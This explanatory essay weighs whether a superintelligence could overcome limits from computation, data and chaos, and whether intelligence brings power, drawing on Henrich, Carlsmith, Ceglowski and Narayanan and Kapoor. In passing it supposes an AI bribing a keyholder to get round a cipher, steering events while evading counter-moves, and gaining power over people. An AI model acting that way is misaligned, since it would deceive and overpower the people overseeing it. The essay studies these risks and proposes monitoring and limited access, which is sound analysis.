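Most encryption depends on limits to computation that are believed but not proven. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity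 agency had confirmed the discovery. Without the details, outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses make an impractical attack practical or only somewhat easier.

The most important limit that is believed but not proven is that P does not equal NP. NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. If the two were equal and the algorithm for solving NP problems were fast in practice, a computer could find encryption keys, and any mathematical proof of reasonable length, almost as easily as it checks them. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine. Aaronson wrote in late November that he felt a proof that P and NP differ was not far off. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, also believes that they differ, but wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* that he does not expect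 to see a proof in his lifetime.

Even if P ≠ NP were proved, a superintelligence might still solve many hard problems in practice. The proof would show that some problems in NP have no algorithm that is fast in every case, but not that typical cases are hard or that any particular cipher is hard to break. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is in general at least as hard as any problem in NP, but in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 points.

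### Three frames of a falling apple

Ord's list also includes the limits of data. Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* argues that a superintelligence could learn far more from a little data than people expect. In the story, people with an average IQ of 140 see stars flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. After about seven weeks they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a kind of picture of another universe. More pictures arrive every ten years, and by the fifth, physicists have worked out enough of that universe's laws to predict nearly everything in it.

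Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it was "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". He accepts a theoretical limit, because each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability.

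Three webcam frames of an apple, at 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, contain about 22 million bits. That is far more than it takes to write down the equations of general relativity, but most of those bits describe the apple's colour and the background, which reveal almost nothing about gravity.

titotal objects that many theories fit the same frames. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Two apples in view would both fall downwards and not visibly towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To explain the fall by attraction, the AI would have to assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple.

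A webcam could not detect the gravitational attraction between the apples. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, this force would move each apple about a billionth of a metre (titotal's figure is smaller because of an arithmetic slip). A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the eighteenth century, he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts. The observations that favoured Einstein over Newton depended on even subtler effects, such as a shift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

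Yudkowsky's claim is defensible if "hypothesis" means only an idea on a list. The spaceship example even supports his claim, because Einstein reached general relativity partly by noticing that gravity and steady acceleration feel the same. But a mind that listed every simple theory could include general relativity before seeing an apple. If the claim is that the frames would give the mind good reason to believe the theory, titotal is right to disagree. titotal's pictures of an apple and some grass were generated by software that contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory, so an AI that deduced either theory from them would have been wrong about the world they showed.

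In a contest inspired by the story, the organiser gave readers two weeks to decode an artificial message, and according to *alien message contest solution*, they solved it in two days. However, a short program had generated the whole message, so it contained all the information needed to find the pattern. In a video of an apple, by contrast, the evidence about gravity may be too faint for the camera to record.

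A real superintelligence would have the internet and would already know Einstein's theory, but it would still lack some data. Ord mentions knowledge that people have never put into words and details of particular situations that nobody has recorded. Some of this could be collected, but some is gone. Sophocles wrote about 120 plays, of which seven survive complete. A superintelligence could write a convincing imitation of a lost play, but if no copy or description remains, it could not know which of the countless possible plays he wrote.

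### Plans that avoid the unpredictable

These limits apply to people too, so a superintelligence could still have a large advantage. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if chaos made planning impossible, people couldn't plan either. Chaos would keep a superintelligence near the human level only if people had already found nearly all the useful patterns in the world, and there is no good reason to believe they have.

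How far a machine could surpass human skill depends on the task. AI Impacts gives the examples of tic-tac-toe, which people can already play perfectly; chess, which machines play far better than any person; and predicting a pinball's path, which nobody could do for more than a few bounces. But a task with an unpredictable part may still leave room for skill. Heninger concedes that professional pinball players do much better than beginners by keeping the ball away from the chaotic part of the table. They catch it on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well, and catch it again when it returns.

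A LessWrong commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post, *superintelligence is not omniscience*, concludes that a capable system would choose plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. It might also find a way around a problem it could not solve. An AI that could not break a cipher, for example, might bribe someone who had the key.

Feedback can also replace foresight. If a player could correct the pinball's path to within a millimetre after every bounce, the error at the next disk might be about five millimetres, but it would never build up. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of working. If any failure ruins the plan, it succeeds about 35% of the time. If the planner can notice each failure and retry that step once, with the same 90% chance, the plan succeeds about 90% of the time.

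Another commenter points out that chaotic systems are easy to steer, because a tiny push at the right moment can have a large effect. But the AI would have to know the system's state and laws accurately enough to predict what a push would do. It would also have to keep measuring and pushing, because the effects of its pushes become unpredictable once it loses contact with the system. Other people or machines watching the same system could counter its pushes, and could make themselves harder to predict by basing some decisions on random numbers.

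So the reply works well when the planner can avoid the unpredictable part, or can see what is happening and correct its mistakes. It doesn't help when the prediction is itself the goal, such as the weather in London on a particular day two years from now, or when a plan has only one chance and depends on a chaotic step. In a chaotic world, a superintelligence could not act like the fictional genius who makes a single small move and walks away, having foreseen every consequence for years. To reach a distant goal, it would have to stay involved and keep adjusting its plan.

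## Does more intelligence bring more power?

To carry out a plan over years, a superintelligence would need power, in the form of money, machines or people who follow its instructions. Many writers expect enough intelligence to bring that power, and their main evidence is the history of our species. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about six million years ago, and human brains are now roughly three times as large as chimpanzee brains. There are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees, which survive only where people leave them enough forest. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, and that our fate could similarly come to depend on a superintelligence.

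In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can shape the AI systems they build.

So a lead in intelligence doesn't always bring control, and anyone making the argument has to explain why it did for humans. The usual explanation is that human intelligence is general. As *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes this view, a bat's echolocation or a bird's navigation suits one way of life, while people can solve nearly any kind of problem and so adapt any environment to themselves.

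### Franklin's sailors

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their success more to "collective brains", the ability of groups to build up knowledge over generations, than to innate intelligence. In 1845, Sir John Franklin's expedition sailed into the Canadian Arctic, where ice trapped its two ships. All 129 men died in a region where Inuit families had lived for centuries. The sailors were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit, but nobody had taught them to hunt seals through the ice or build snow houses.

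Sometimes individual cleverness is even harmful. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it safe by a long process of soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that small amounts of the poison do serious harm over many years but are too faint to taste. A clever cook who skipped a step would therefore notice nothing wrong, and would have stayed healthier by copying her mother.

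According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Herrmann and colleagues found that children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about the physical world, but far better on social tasks. Adults would easily beat chimpanzees on the physical problems too, but they have had years of teaching, so it is hard to say how much of their lead comes from their brains.

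The timing also supports Henrich's argument. People with brains like ours have existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time they were rare and had little control over other species. Nearly all the growth in human power came in the last 12,000 years or so, without any increase in brain size.

But culture doesn't accumulate without intelligence. In Derex and Boyd's *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), people and simple computer programs designed virtual artefacts. Human reasoning contributed a lot, although groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated person could in the same time. Miu and Morgan (2020) simulated populations in *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*. Those that did best on hard tasks consisted of highly intelligent individuals who mostly recombined existing ideas. *Representational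 capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* notes that cumulative culture appears only once individuals are good enough at solving problems.

The two explanations are therefore more compatible than they first seem. Bostrom had already credited human brains with making complex societies and accumulated knowledge possible in a short 2009 essay, also called *Superintelligence*. On this combined view, a modest improvement in brains took our ancestors past a threshold, and culture produced most of the gains that followed.

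### A threshold that people have already crossed

If humans succeeded by crossing a threshold, AI may have no similar threshold left to cross. Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that symbolic language and cumulative technology were steps from having none to having some. A species can go from no physics to some physics only once, and after that it can only improve on what it has. Vinding also doubts that human ability is as far from the maximum as people imagine. In chess, Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2,882 is much closer to Vinding's estimate for perfect play, about 3,600, than to a beginner's rating of about 300.

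However, a small gap on a scale can decide a contest. Carlsen could expect to score less than 2% of the available points against an opponent rated 700 points higher. History also has examples of lopsided power without a step from zero to one. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in the middle of his own army. Both sides had language, cumulative technology and the same kind of brain. Disease and civil war had weakened the empire, and local allies helped conquer it, but steel, horses and experience of other wars also gave the Spaniards a large advantage. Vinding is probably right that a superintelligence would not be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees, but it would not need to be in order to overpower us.

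### Machines that start with the culture

Henrich's theory suggests that a brilliant machine with no culture would be as helpless as Franklin's sailors, which is close to Chollet's reason for doubting an intelligence explosion. But developers train AI systems on a large share of everything people have written. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words. Reading them at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would take a person about 250,000 years.

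Such systems could also add to that culture quickly. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* names three things that drive innovation: how much people interact, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how varied their ideas and practices are. AI systems have a big advantage over humans in the first two. If one copy finds a better method, its developer can send an exact description to every other copy within minutes, while a human master might need years to train one apprentice.

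AI copies are weaker in variety, because a million copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Derex and Boyd found that large groups did best when they were only partly connected, and a developer could imitate this by keeping teams of copies apart for a while. Using several different models would probably help more. Training data also leave out skills that nobody wrote down, such as how an experienced hunter judges whether ice will hold.

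The cultural explanation weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, but it doesn't imply that AI will be weak. It suggests that a large population of machines that share what they learn is more likely to gain power than a single, very intelligent machine.

### Einstein's cat and the emu war

In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Ceglowski gave comic counterexamples to the idea that intelligence brings control. He said that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a cat carrier, however much he knew about cats. Albert Einstein would have had to use force to get his cat in, and he might still have failed. Ceglowski concluded that an AI might struggle to get people to do what it wanted, even if it had a body.

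These examples show that intelligence is no use without some means of acting, and that a smarter creature can't always make another obey at a particular moment. But people get unwilling cats to the vet every day using food, towels and closed doors, and they decide what their cats eat, whether they go outside and whether they have kittens. Einstein could fail to make his cat obey and still control nearly everything in its life. People are also easier to persuade than cats because they understand arguments, and AI systems have learned human language and can already out-argue expert debaters.

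Ceglowski's other example is the emu war of 1932, in which Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to stop emus from raiding farmers' wheat. The birds scattered whenever the soldiers opened fire. By the commander's own count, nearly 10,000 rounds killed fewer than 1,000 of about 20,000 emus, and the army gave up.

But the army had sent only a handful of men and two guns. The government later offered a bounty, and in six months of 1934 hunters claimed it for more than 57,000 emus. Farmers also put up fences. In the previous century, settlers had helped to wipe out the emus of Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island. The emu war shows that the more intelligent side can fail if it uses a bad method and makes little effort. But the more intelligent side can try again with a better method, so one failure doesn't mean the other side is safe.

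Ceglowski's more serious objection resembles Henrich's theory. He said that if someone stranded Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could make microchips again. An AI with an internet connection would be less isolated, but it would still depend on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them. Until robots could run that industry, an AI that got rid of people would soon run out of replacement parts.

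### Power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the debate would be clearer without the word "intelligence". They argue that nobody can rank different species on a single scale of intelligence, and that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools have made them powerful enough to change the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

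Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps. First, AI systems gain more power as they become more capable. Then the powerful systems act against human interests. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by auditing AI systems, monitoring them and giving each one access only to what its job requires. For example, a bank's AI could be very good at detecting fraud without being able to move any money.

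In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people at a few tasks that depend on speed, such as chess, where a human partner can do little more than defer to the program. But they predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten expert persuaders at changing opinions, but this doesn't refute the prediction about persuasion, because the people in those experiments risked a pound at most.

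Under this distinction, an AI's power depends largely on what people allow it to do, which is reassuring only if they keep limiting it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that when a person has to approve every decision, the approval often becomes a formality, or the company loses to a less careful competitor. They still expect companies to keep control of AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and they want regulation to reinforce this. But that incentive weakens as mistakes become rarer. The owners of a system that was nearly always right would have good reasons to let it do more, and they could voluntarily give it a great deal of power.

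### How fast can institutions change?

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the effects of AI to take decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around it. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

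Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they place this view between two others. Many AI executives, they write, take the technology seriously but ignore the obstacles between a new ability and its effects, while defenders of existing institutions recognise the obstacles but treat those institutions as fixed.

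Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials would still take years, as Kelly would point out. Kapoor and colleagues treat this obstacle as a starting point and ask how to make testing faster, for instance by doing more of it on computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of self-improving AI has also changed. In 2025, they rejected scenarios in which AI suddenly races ahead. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In a later note, he predicted that even if AI did every task anyone could specify, people would still do the hard-to-define work between the tasks. He welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control, and he worries about AI improving itself without any human involvement.

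This account applies best to power that people hand over when they adopt a product. It applies much less well to power taken by force, and the 2025 essay explicitly leaves out military AI. Hospitals have to change how they work before AI can cure their patients, but force doesn't require the target's cooperation. Pizarro could use steel swords against the Inca without the Inca adopting them first, and an attacker who used AI to disable a country's power grid wouldn't need that country's institutions to adapt.

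### Ten million researcher-years

AI could become very powerful without being able to do anything people can't. Carlsmith lists some ordinary advantages of computers. A chip's clock speed is about ten million times a neuron's maximum firing rate, though this doesn't mean a computer thinks ten million times as fast. A computer can also fill a warehouse, it doesn't get tired, and its owner can copy the software. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while an AI might copy itself in seconds or minutes.

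Suppose a developer runs a million copies of an AI that is exactly as good as a competent human researcher but works ten times as fast. Each copy does ten researcher-years of work a year, so together they do ten million. UNESCO counted about nine million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018. The developer would have more research labour than all of humanity and could direct it at whatever it chose. If the copies also worked 168 hours a week instead of 40, they would supply 42 million researcher-years a year.

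However, a copy running at ten times human speed can do only ten years of thinking in a year, or 42 if it works around the clock instead of 40 hours a week. Suppose a project needs 1,000 researcher-years, and 1% of the work, or ten years, must be done in sequence. At ten times human speed, that part takes a year, however many copies there are. A thousand copies could finish the rest in about five weeks and a million could finish it in under an hour, so the extra 999,000 copies would shorten the project by about five weeks at most.

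The extra copies help most with work that splits into independent parts. *Superintelligence 5*, another guide from the reading group on Bostrom's book, says the same about collective superintelligence in general. Each copy can check a different file for security flaws, read different papers or test a different protein design on a computer. Surveillance divides especially well. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of 16 million. A million fast copies could do the work of ten million full-time watchers.

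Other work is hard to divide. A proof may need one idea before any of the later ones are possible, and a negotiation with one person can't go faster than that person talks. A million copies with one telescope still have to share it. Large designs also need coordination. If each manager could supervise ten others, a million workers would need six layers of management and about 111,000 managers, although copies could probably pass messages more quickly and accurately than people do.

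Copies are also bad at catching one another's mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each miss a certain flaw 20% of the time, all ten miss it only about once in ten million cases. If the reviewers are copies that think identically, all ten miss it 20% of the time. Real copies fall in between, because different instructions make them behave differently. Narayanan fears that science will suffer from this problem as more researchers rely on the same few models.

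### Firms and states

Organisations already do things that no individual could. Boeing and Airbus, for example, build hundreds of airliners a year. *What Makes Us Smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) credits political, legal and scientific institutions with turning "mindless mobs into wise crowds". People have lived with organisations more capable than themselves for centuries and have kept some control over them through laws, competition and elections, so perhaps they could do the same with AI.

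Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi take the comparison further in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They date the singularity to the Industrial Revolution and argue that large AI models resemble libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which organise what people know and do. They think it is a mistake to see these models as future agents with aims of their own. The comparison explains a lot about how a language model uses other people's writing. But developers now sell AI systems that can work on a programming project for a day by themselves, which a library can't do.

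AI also differs from a firm or a state in ways that matter for control. An organisation is often no better than its best member at tasks that can't be split among its members, which is why Kasparov could beat thousands of coordinated opponents at chess. It also can't copy that member, while an AI developer can run as many copies of its best system as its chips allow.

An organisation also depends on people who may refuse to cooperate. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. Employees strike, resign and leak documents. Copies of one AI would be less likely to disagree with each other, so a million of them might all refuse a terrible order or all obey it.

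Carlsmith adds that human abilities limit even the largest corporations and human values guide them, but neither would be true of a corporation without people. Ordinary firms and states also need people as workers, customers, taxpayers or soldiers, so they have a reason to keep people alive and fairly content. An organisation of AI systems that ran its own factories would have no such reason unless its goals included human welfare.

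Such an organisation would also face firms and states with their own AI, so its power would depend on its lead over them. In the example, a developer with the only million copies would control about 53% of the world's research labour. If those copies were split equally among ten rivals, each would control only about 5%.
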